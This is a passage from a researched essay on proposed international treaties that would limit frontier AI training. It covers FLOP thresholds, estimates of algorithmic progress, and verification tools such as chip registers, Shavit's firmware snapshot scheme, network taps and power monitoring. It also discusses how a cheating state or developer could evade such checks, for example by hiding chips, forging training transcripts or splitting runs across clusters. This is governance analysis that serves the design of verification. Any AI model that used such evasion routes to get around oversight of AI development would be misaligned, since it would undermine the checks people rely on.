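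Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the ban. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the ban for two more years or let it end. This approach borrows from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study the ozone layer before they had settled on any cuts in the chemicals that damage it, but the AI limits would apply from the first day.

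A short term would make signing easier, since a government would not have to bind itself for a generation based on today's estimates. But a deadlock could then end the ban while the danger was as great as ever. Under the MIRI draft, the limits instead stay until both the United States and China agree to relax them. That is the obvious choice for someone who thinks superintelligence would probably be fatal, but a government that expects large benefits from AI will see it as giving those two countries a permanent veto over its economy.

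### Smaller steps

Public appeals for a prohibition have been much less specific. In October 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. The statement did not set a FLOP limit or provide for inspectors. Scher and colleagues present their agreement as one form such a prohibition might take in practice.

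They accept that governments are not ready for a test ban, and sketch a path of smaller measures between the United States and China. The two countries would start with research into verification and a joint declaration on responsible AI, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. Later they would exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems, the location of their data centres and the hardware inside. They would also notify each other before major training runs, which would not prohibit any runs but would give both governments practice in declaring and counting them. They would negotiate the ban itself and try out the inspections only after these steps.

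Another modest option is to prepare for a halt now and decide later whether to call one. Governments would track chips, develop hardware that can report what it is doing, and train inspectors while AI development continued. The annotated draft on the book's website acknowledges that worried governments might prefer this, but advises against it, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and probably won't become much clearer before it is too late.

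## Where to set the limit on training

Every version of the ban needs a numerical limit on training, and negotiators would have little evidence for choosing one. Nobody can reliably predict a model's capability, so the drafts limit the number of computing operations used in training (FLOP), which a developer can estimate beforehand and an inspector can check during the run.

### Why the drafts count operations

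Developers can estimate a run's compute before it starts with the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, because they choose the number of weights (N) and training tokens (D) in advance. Once the run has started, an inspector can multiply the number of chips by their top speed and the hours they have worked, which gives an upper bound on the compute used even if the developer reveals nothing about the model. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues add in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that large runs cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies. A threshold as low as MIRI's has less of this advantage.

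Pistillo and colleagues want governments to use a threshold as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. If a filter catches a harmless model, its developer has some extra paperwork, but a ban would stop anyone from having the model at all. The MIRI draft uses its lower threshold as a filter, but it bans training runs above its ceiling on the basis of compute alone, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exemption.

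The 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was also a proxy for what concerned negotiators, which was new and larger warheads. Designers could partly evade it by testing a large weapon at reduced yield and calculating how it would perform at full yield. But yield measures the result of a test, so the limit allowed the same size of explosion in 1990 as in 1974, whatever the warhead's design. FLOP measure the computation used to train a model, and developers get more capability from each operation every year. A fixed FLOP limit therefore permits increasingly capable models.

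### MIRI's three lines

Scher and colleagues would monitor training above 10²² FLOP, forbid post-training above 10²³ and forbid all training above 10²⁴. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains these limits, starting from the fact that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or a system that could do AI research by itself.

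Scaling laws are curves fitted to small training runs, and developers use them to predict how accurately a larger model will guess the next token. It is hard to tell from this accuracy whether the model will be able to do research or design a weapon. The curves also assume that methods and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard.

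The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is slightly below what developers had used to train models near the frontier in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with openly released weights, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. A run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars. MIRI did not think the models of that time were dangerous in the relevant sense. It set the ceiling lower to leave a margin for error, partly because it expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into effect.

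The monitoring line is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models of that size had so far seemed harmless. MIRI describes both lines as gambles. The first gamble is that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods known when the treaty starts. The second is that secret research after that date won't make 10²² FLOP enough to train one.

The fog argument supports a low limit but not a specific one, and other drafters have chosen much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, whose ceilings range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

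### How long a forbidden run takes

Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume it averages 40 per cent of that speed.

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip per day

10²⁴ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 29,000 chip-days

A thousand such chips would reach the ceiling in about 29 days, and ten thousand would reach it in under three days. At the 2025 price of roughly $30,000 a chip, a thousand cost about $30 million, which many companies and nearly all governments could afford.

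The limit on training therefore depends on a second limit, on how many chips people may keep without declaring them. Scher and colleagues set it at 16 H100s or their equivalent. States must declare any larger cluster and house it in a monitored facility. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's own estimate is two years, because it assumes 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. On either estimate, the run would be unusually long, and the owner would have to keep it hidden throughout.

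The post-training limit has much less protection of this kind. Sixteen chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in about six months at the slower rate and in 73 days at MIRI's faster rate. An owner with half a million dollars' worth of undeclared chips could break that limit well within a year.

### How better methods erode the limit

Researchers call the falling compute cost of a given capability algorithmic progress, although better training data accounts for some of it. If the cost falls by a factor g each year, a run at the limit will match an older run R times its size after

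t = ln R ÷ ln g years.

A training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about what outsiders estimate for GPT-4, is 20 times MIRI's ceiling. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the largest legal run would match it after about 2.7 years. If they become six times as efficient each year, it would take about 1.7 years.

The standard estimate was long that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance by a factor of three each year. Anson Ho and colleagues calculated that figure in 2024 from language models released between 2012 and 2023, considering only pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two to six.

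Several newer estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, took a series of scores on an index of benchmarks and measured how fast the least compute used to reach each one fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. But the results for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, and a commenter objected that a method with such a spread could not be reliable. Scher's own overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

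*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes a similar comparison and finds a median of about tenfold, with a range of 2 to 400, but calls the method quite unreliable. Ho, who now considers threefold too low, estimates tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. The tenfold estimate includes post-training.

Some lower estimates measure something narrower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers a rate of about threefold from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6-fold when data and model size stay fixed. The table applies these rates to MIRI's ceiling and, in the last column, to a larger run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

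| Yearly improvement | Where the figure comes from | Years until a legal run matches 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Years until it matches 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 6.4 | 9.8 |
| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | Upper end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 20-fold | MIRI | 1.0 | 1.5 |

At these rates of progress, the treaty's date matters about as much as its limit. The thousandfold gap between the lowest and highest proposed ceilings equals about six years of progress at threefold a year, or three years at tenfold. MIRI's ceiling is only a factor of three below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. If a treaty took a year to come into force, even threefold progress would use up that margin by then.

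Progress might not continue at this pace under a ban. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho's earlier work found between 2012 and 2023. They altered small models one component at a time and measured how much compute each change saved. Together, these changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, and other innovations described in the literature accounted for less than another factor of ten.

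Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM network it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. When they extended the trend to the much larger runs of 2023, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data accounted for most of the gain they could explain.

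Much of the algorithmic progress that seemed to come from new ideas may have come from a few old ones that helped more as training runs got bigger. If so, a cap on the size of runs would also stop a good part of algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that past gains would have been much smaller without growing compute. Researchers also need chips to test new methods, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that restricting compute may slow the search for such methods.

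This is encouraging for the drafters, but the evidence is thin. The largest of these experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's ceiling. Ho also suspects that better data explains much of the recent improvement, and a cap on FLOP would not stop developers from improving their data. The rates in the table are probably too high for a working ban, but they apply in full to the years before one takes effect.

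### Capability that the count leaves out

A developer can also make a model more capable without adding to its training compute, for example by using more compute at inference to let the model reason for longer or to choose the best of a thousand answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the laws that use training thresholds and found that none attaches any duty to inference. It suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that samples repeatedly and reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but a hundredfold reduction would bring one of today's largest runs under MIRI's ceiling.

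*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes to score a model by adding the logarithm of its training compute to the logarithm of its inference compute, each with its own weight. With equal weights, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would score the same as one trained with 10²⁶ if the first model used a hundred times as much compute for inference. This score may describe capability better than training compute alone, but it would be hard to use as a limit on training, because inspectors approving a run can't know how much inference compute the model's future users will use.

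Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, replies that dangerous amounts of inference might only be possible on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. But if a model became dangerous with only modest amounts of inference, inspectors would have to monitor small clusters as well.

A developer could also split one large run among many small clusters. Sixty undeclared clusters of 16 chips each, 960 chips in total, could in principle reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, although slow connections between them would lengthen this. The MIRI draft prohibits this by counting chips that work together over a network as one cluster. It also limits the memory of an undeclared cluster to 1,280 gigabytes, so that a large model would not fit in a single cluster during training. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic this creates between sites, but admits that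 a competent adversary might disguise it. Methods that let clusters exchange data less often would weaken both safeguards, so the draft restricts research on them.

A developer could also avoid the limit by training in stages. It could train a small model legally, then enlarge it and train it again, or build a new model from parts of existing ones. One remedy is to count the compute used to train all of a model's ancestors as well as the model itself, and *Beyond Training* describes a detailed proposal for doing this under the EU's AI Act. But inspectors would then need reliable records for every ancestor. Applied strictly, this rule would also forbid even the slightest adjustment to any existing model above the limit, which is why MIRI gives post-training a separate allowance.

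For some open models that allowance is generous. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts ordinary fine-tuning at less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training. MIRI's 10²³ FLOP is over 3 per cent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. An earlier survey that Epoch AI cites found that a single improvement made after pre-training usually helped as much as increasing training compute 5 to 30 times. Developers have already applied many of these techniques, and the gains don't simply multiply. Even so, legally modifying a strong open model could produce a far more capable model than a new training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would.

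Post-training can substitute for size to some extent. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Lowering the allowance would prevent some of this, but it would also stop companies from adapting models to harmless uses and would be hard to enforce on private copies.

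Finally, a developer can train a small model on a large one's output, which is called distillation. The small model then needs far less compute to reach a similar standard. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the performance of Google's BERT language model for about 3 per cent of the training compute. A count of the small model's training compute leaves out the compute used to train the large one.

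The MIRI draft also would not count the computation the large model uses to write the answers, since writing them adjusts no weights. At two operations per weight for each token, the biggest Llama 3.1 model would need about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to write a trillion tokens, which is most of what the ceiling allows for an entire training run. A treaty could count this computation, but developers could still train on text that others had generated earlier.

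Distillation, however, makes existing capabilities cheaper without taking them much beyond the large model's level, so a ban on larger models would also limit the small ones copied from them. For drafters whose main fear is superintelligence, distillation is therefore a less serious problem than inference or post-training. It matters more to a government worried about what a terrorist could do with a model as good as today's best.

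### Lowering the limit over time

The proposals generally deal with erosion by allowing the limit to be revised. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that any fixed threshold will go out of date and recommends that regulators be able to change it quickly, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can lower the limits at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it, so either the United States or China could block a permanent reduction. Evaluations of newly trained models would help the technical body judge when to lower the limits, but would reveal little about methods kept secret.

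A lower limit also does nothing about models that developers trained legally the year before. The limit on undeclared clusters would have to fall too, from 16 chips to one within about two and a half years at threefold progress a year, or within 14 months at tenfold. After that, governments would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the limit fell, finding hidden chips would be the first part of enforcement to fail.

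This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well, despite the drawbacks. If the restrictions slowed progress to 20 per cent a year, it would be about 16 years before a legal run could match one 20 times over the limit. Barnett thinks some restriction on research is probably necessary if governments want to hold AI back for more than a few months.

But inspectors can check a developer's methods against the approved list only if the developer declares the run, and developers don't have to declare runs below 10²² FLOP. Barnett also rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, so restrictions could preserve only the margin left when they began. They would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves, because the draft's main checks are interviews with human researchers and records of where they work.

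## How a forbidden training run could be detected

Seismometers on other continents can detect an underground nuclear explosion without the cooperation of the state that set it off, but a training run sends out no comparable signal. It uses electricity and gives off heat, but so do the same chips when they are used to answer customers' questions or model the climate.

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) compares verifying AI with verifying the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, although their first stages were identical. Inspectors told the two apart by their neutron signatures. A model's weights and code offer no comparable signal. However, the article is mostly about whether a military model would obey orders or escalate a conflict, which is much harder to check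 than a limit on training. To check such a limit, inspectors need to know how many chips a developer has, how long the chips have run and whether they were training a model.

Verifiers would still have to find undeclared chips and check what the declared ones are doing. These are separate tasks, because even perfect records from every registered data centre would not reveal chips in an unregistered warehouse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on this division.

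### Finding undeclared chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips from the factory rather than relying on searches for secret data centres. Such sites would be hard to find because the world has tens of thousands of data centres, only a small fraction of which hold AI chips, and from a distance an AI chip looks much like any other computer hardware. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan accounts for about 90 per cent of production, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*.

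Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (named after a Google DeepMind language model), describes how the tracking could work. Cameras would monitor the key machines in each plant so that inspectors could count the silicon wafers produced. The wafers would then travel under seal to the factories that cut and package them, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any that went missing. Each finished chip would have a unique number, recorded with the owner's name in an international directory, and the owner would report any resale or loss. To guard against secret factories, governments would also track the lithography machines that print the circuits. Scher and Thiergart think this could probably prevent covert chip production for years.

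Similar rules appear in Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China to regulate AI. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends them against the charge that they amount to a global panopticon. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, much as American manufacturers and pharmacies do when they handle controlled medicines such as Xanax. The comparison seems about right for the paperwork, but a chip register, unlike a drug register, can't tolerate small losses. A 1 per cent error in a register of ten million H100-class chips would leave 100,000 chips unaccounted for. Running together at the speed assumed in the previous section, they could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. The missing chips would probably be scattered or broken, but inspectors would have to check.

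Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for than new ones. Scher and Thiergart wrote in late 2024 that millions existed and that they knew of no central record of them. They propose a low-tech remedy in which states would report where their AI chips are, and inspectors would count them and check a random sample. Cameras and perimeter controls would then ensure that no chips leave. Governments could start on this at once if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in.

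A chip could also report its location. A server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent puts the chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can slow the reply down but can't speed it up. However, anyone who extracts the key can have a different device reply in the chip's place. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a capable state. They expect better-protected ones to take at least two years.

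American lawmakers want to track chips for a different purpose, to stop them from being smuggled to China. According to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, in 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require location tracking for exported advanced chips. Senators included a companion version in their annual defence bill. If the measure passes, a treaty could build on the technology, though other governments may be slow to trust an American-designed tracking system.

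Satellites and electricity records provide a check on the register. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that data centres and their power sources are visible physical infrastructure, and that an agreement could oblige operators to hand over logs once somebody has identified their sites. How much this helps depends on how small a site the treaty needs to detect. Scher and Thiergart think a search for hidden data centres might be effective if the treaty covered only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. Including its share of the servers and cooling, an H100 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a site that size would need about 70 megawatts, as much as some 50,000 American homes. Such a site could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months and 10²⁴ in only 14 hours.

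A thousand chips could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in a month while drawing about 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as a large hospital. Many ordinary industrial buildings use as much power, so remote sensing suits a treaty with a high limit far better than it suits MIRI's.

Hidden sites also need people to build and run them, and some of those people may talk. Baker and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and the usual work of intelligence agencies. Suppose that 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. But nobody knows the true figure for any given country, and a government would pick its staff for loyalty. In a 2025 Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider such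 methods too unreliable to verify an agreement on their own, but useful alongside others because governments can set them up quickly.

### Shavit's scheme for declared chips

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out what the chips have been used for. Shavit proposed an early detailed method for doing this, and most later designs borrow from it. The method assumes that a chip owner would like to break the rules but will do so only if it can still appear to comply.

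A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers spread its weights over many chips, each of which holds a slice and updates it at every step of training. Under Shavit's scheme, each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would pause the chip at random moments and copy the slice to storage that the owner controls. In his worked example, this happens about once every ten days.

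The firmware also calculates a hash of the copy, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint because finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible. It stores the hash where the owner can't alter it, so the owner can keep the weights secret for the time being but can't substitute different ones later. The timing of the copying has to be random because an owner who could predict it would load harmless weights just beforehand.

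Inspectors then pick chips at random from the directory and visit them or have the owner ship the servers to a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Ideally, chips would send their logs remotely, but someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features. Shavit expects that most such attacks would damage the chip in ways an inspector could see.

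Finally, the developer has to show which training run produced each snapshot. Inspectors cannot tell how large a run was from a slice of its weights, so the developer keeps a transcript of every run, containing its settings, its training data in order, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. Training from the same weights with the same data and settings gives almost the same result. Inspectors can therefore choose pairs of neighbouring copies, repeat the training between them and check whether they arrive at the second copy, with a small allowance for hardware noise. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole run. If the transcript passes these checks, inspectors can use it to work out how many FLOP the run used.

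The developer doesn't have to show this material to the inspectors directly. It hands over only hashes of the transcript until the comparison, which takes place on a cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

The weakest part of the scheme is the test of the transcript. Shavit adapted it from proof of learning, a technique that lets a developer show that it trained a particular model, and researchers had already found ways to forge such proofs. A treaty needs a stronger test, because the forger would know the genuine transcript and a government might be willing to use more compute on a fake than it had used on the forbidden run. Shavit had no method provably safe against such forgery and listed it as an open problem. It helps the inspectors that the developer must commit to a transcript before knowing which tests they will use, and that they can keep some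 tests secret, as the IAEA does.

A developer might also report one long run as several short ones, each within the limit. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short recorded number. This works for new models, but post-training starts from a trained model, so inspectors would need either that model's training history or a list of approved starting points.

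Some chips would remain outside the system. The firmware can't easily tell a training run from a climate simulation, so Shavit would exempt a fraction of the chips at first. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Because of these chips and ordinary gaming processors, the scheme can't reliably detect runs below a certain size.

### How many chips inspectors must sample

Suppose that a share *f* of all the chips took part in a forbidden run and that inspectors examine *n* chips chosen at random. The chance that they miss every guilty chip is

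(1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the chips were used in a forbidden training run and inspectors examine 300 chips at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one that was used. Finding one is enough to expose the run. The table gives the number of inspections needed for other shares.

| Share of chips misused | Inspections for a 95% chance of detection | Inspections for a 99% chance |
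|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The total number of chips doesn't appear in the formula, but it matters a great deal, because a run of a given size takes up a smaller share of a larger stock. That share is

f = H ÷ (a × T × C),

where H is the size of the run in FLOP, a the FLOP one chip performs in a day, T the length of the run in days and C the number of chips in the pool. With the H100 figures from the previous section, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP spread over a year needs only 79 chips. In a pool of 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 3,800 over the year to have a 95 per cent chance of catching one. In a pool of ten million they would have to examine about 380,000. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses a hundred times as many chips, so 3,800 inspections would again be enough in the larger pool.

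Shavit's equation also accounts for the chance that a chip used in the forbidden run has logged a snapshot. With one snapshot every ten days on average and a 30-day inspection period, that chance is 1 − e⁻³, or 95 per cent. Shavit then estimated the staff needed to enforce a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Detecting a run within 30 days of its end with 90 per cent probability would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check a thousand chips a year, that requires 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. MIRI's ceiling is a tenth as high and would require more than 2,300 inspectors by the same arithmetic.

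All these figures assume that every chip is in the directory. If the forbidden run took place entirely on undeclared chips, the chance of detecting it would be zero, however many declared chips were inspected. The percentage is therefore the chance of detecting a run on chips in the directory, not the chance of catching a cheating state.

The calculation also assumes that inspecting a chip used in the run always exposes the violation. If tampering or a forged transcript fools the inspectors half the time, 300 inspections have only a 78 per cent chance of catching a run that uses 1 per cent of the chips. The chips must be selected at random, and their owners must have no chance to swap them before the inspectors arrive. Several owners might each contribute a few chips to a joint run, so Shavit proposes that an international inspectorate treat the world's chips as one pool. A violator gains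 very little by using fewer chips for longer, because the run then spans more rounds of inspection.

False alarms are a separate difficulty. If faulty logs made one in every thousand compliant chips appear to have been used in a forbidden run, inspecting 300 compliant chips would carry a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Governments would have to decide beforehand how much evidence justifies an accusation.

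Snapshots taken before a run crosses the limit also cannot prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. Shavit's guarantee covers only runs at least twice the size of the threshold, though inspectors can set their detection threshold at half the legal limit or lower. But monthly inspections would be too infrequent to stop a forbidden run that a cluster can finish in two days. To stop it before it finishes, inspectors need instruments that monitor the chips while they are running.

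### Instruments outside the chip

Shavit's scheme depends on trusting the chip, which is difficult when a rival country designed it. Harack and colleagues observe that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They see more promise in devices placed elsewhere in the data centre. These can be simple and made in older factories, and both sides can examine the design. Harack's team thinks the devices might be ready after as little as several months of concentrated work, whereas new features inside chips would take years to spread.

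Many of these devices would support what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator lists the jobs its chips have done, inspectors confirm a large part of the list, and the chip time left over must be too little for a forbidden run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 95 per cent of them, 15,000 remain unexplained, about half of what a run would need to reach MIRI's ceiling. After two months, there would be enough unexplained time for such a run. Small errors add up, so the accounting has to be very accurate or the limit has to be high.

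One type of device records a cluster's network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to hash and timestamp everything that enters or leaves the cluster. If inspectors asked later, the operator would have to show that the jobs it declared match the recorded traffic. The paper does not cover undeclared clusters. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists several practical questions about the hardware, including whether a light signal split off from the fibre would need amplifying and whether factories could make enough taps in time. It recommends starting with a demonstration on a data centre that does only inference.

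Another option is to make large training runs impractical by limiting the connections between chips. During training, chips have to repeatedly share corrections for all of a model's weights. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, one full set of corrections is as large as the weights themselves, about 800 gigabytes, while a chatbot's answer is a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart suggested groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and a link to the outside that would be fast enough for text but too slow for corrections.

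MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* has since tested this on real AI chips and found that such limits separate training from inference. In 2026 the engineering company Amodo Design built a prototype that applies them to individual trays of chips in a server rack. The method is especially attractive because it needs no access to the developer's code. But a sealed group of 128 H100s could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven and a half months, and the post-training limit in just over three weeks. Under MIRI's thresholds, the groups would have to be smaller or inspectors would also have to monitor activity inside them.

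Power meters could show signs of a training run while it is under way. The chips in a training run work in step, alternating between calculation and communication, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. Inference for many users draws power less regularly. But in 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to tell the two apart from such measurements if a state was trying to disguise its training.

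Recent results are more encouraging. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a statistical test that accumulates evidence continuously and can raise an alarm at any time without increasing its rate of false alarms. Over a long run, the test caught most of the disguised training within a day, though it missed some runs. Detection within a day would leave weeks to stop a run on a thousand chips before it passed MIRI's ceiling, but only hours to stop one on 20,000.

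*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares what an operator says a chip is doing with the current the chip draws. The measurements came from an Nvidia H200, with sensors supplied by Amodo. Sensors this close to the chip pick up more detail than a meter on the whole building, but a treaty would need a very large number of them, each protected against tampering.

Cryptography offers the most exact evidence but so far requires the most computation. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof for 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to verify. Producing proofs takes roughly 72 times as much chip time as ordinary inference, and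 94 times under the heaviest load tested. An operator could hardly prove every reply, but proving a random one in a thousand would add only about 7 per cent to chip time.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such proofs could help to verify compliance with requirements to slow AI development. They would help to verify a ban on training only indirectly. An operator could show that its chips had been used to answer customers, but the proof covers only the replies, so inspectors would still have to account for the chips' remaining hours. Shavit judged in 2023 that cryptographic proofs of training itself were too inefficient for large models.

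### How ready the methods are

A cheating state might keep chips off the register, tamper with registered ones, forge its training records, spread a run over many sites or disguise training as permitted work. No single method deals with all of these, so Baker and colleagues combine six largely independent "layers". Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own if states built it fully.

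| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | Gives the fullest view of what a chip does | Unsolved technical problems; suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices compare traffic between chips with declared jobs | Could work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
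| Analogue sensors | Meters estimate total computing; trusted chips repeat samples of declared jobs | Could work with existing chips | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Simple and ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well people lie |
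| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | A state can do it alone | Hard for other countries to check |

The RAND working paper is based on the literature and 18 expert interviews, and it had not been formally peer reviewed. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they say the hardware-based layers will probably be open to evasion until researchers have made substantial progress. They call for pilot projects and for teams that try to defeat the devices. The layers based on people are available sooner, but their effectiveness is the hardest to measure.

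Baker and colleagues also address an easier problem than the one MIRI's treaty poses, because they consider only computing that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s working for two months would do about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times MIRI's ceiling. The ability to detect computing on that scale would support a treaty with a limit of perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP or more, but it would not cover some smaller runs that the MIRI draft forbids.

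Estimates of when the tools could be ready vary widely. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can split training across distant sites with little loss. Their plan requires the parties to jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, where programs could examine each side's secret models without revealing them to the other side.

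Scher and Thiergart think verification would probably be feasible even if governments needed it very soon, because inspectors with enough physical access can make up for missing technology. Of the new hardware options, they favour sealing a secure processor and an AI chip together in a casing that destroys the chip if opened. Developing this might take one or two years, and producing it and fitting it to existing chips another year.

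Among the experts whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted, optimists expected that verification hardware good enough for rival states could be produced at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought it impossible. They may have disagreed partly because they had different opponents in mind. A device that stops a company from cutting corners is an ordinary engineering project, but it is much harder to make one that stays secure when a hostile government can keep it in its own building and take it apart at leisure. The board notes that the confidential-computing features in recent chips, which let two parties run an agreed program on each other's secret data, probably wouldn't be secure against every state.

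By the end of 2026 there were several prototypes but no system ready for use. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert who used AI agents for much of the research, concludes that a treaty signed now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites until verification tools made it possible to reopen them. This seems right, and it is an important qualification to the drafts that would let existing chatbots keep running. Inspectors can confirm with a simple meter that a building is switched off, but they would need nearly all the technology described above to show that a busy data centre is doing only inference.

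### A monitoring network for AI

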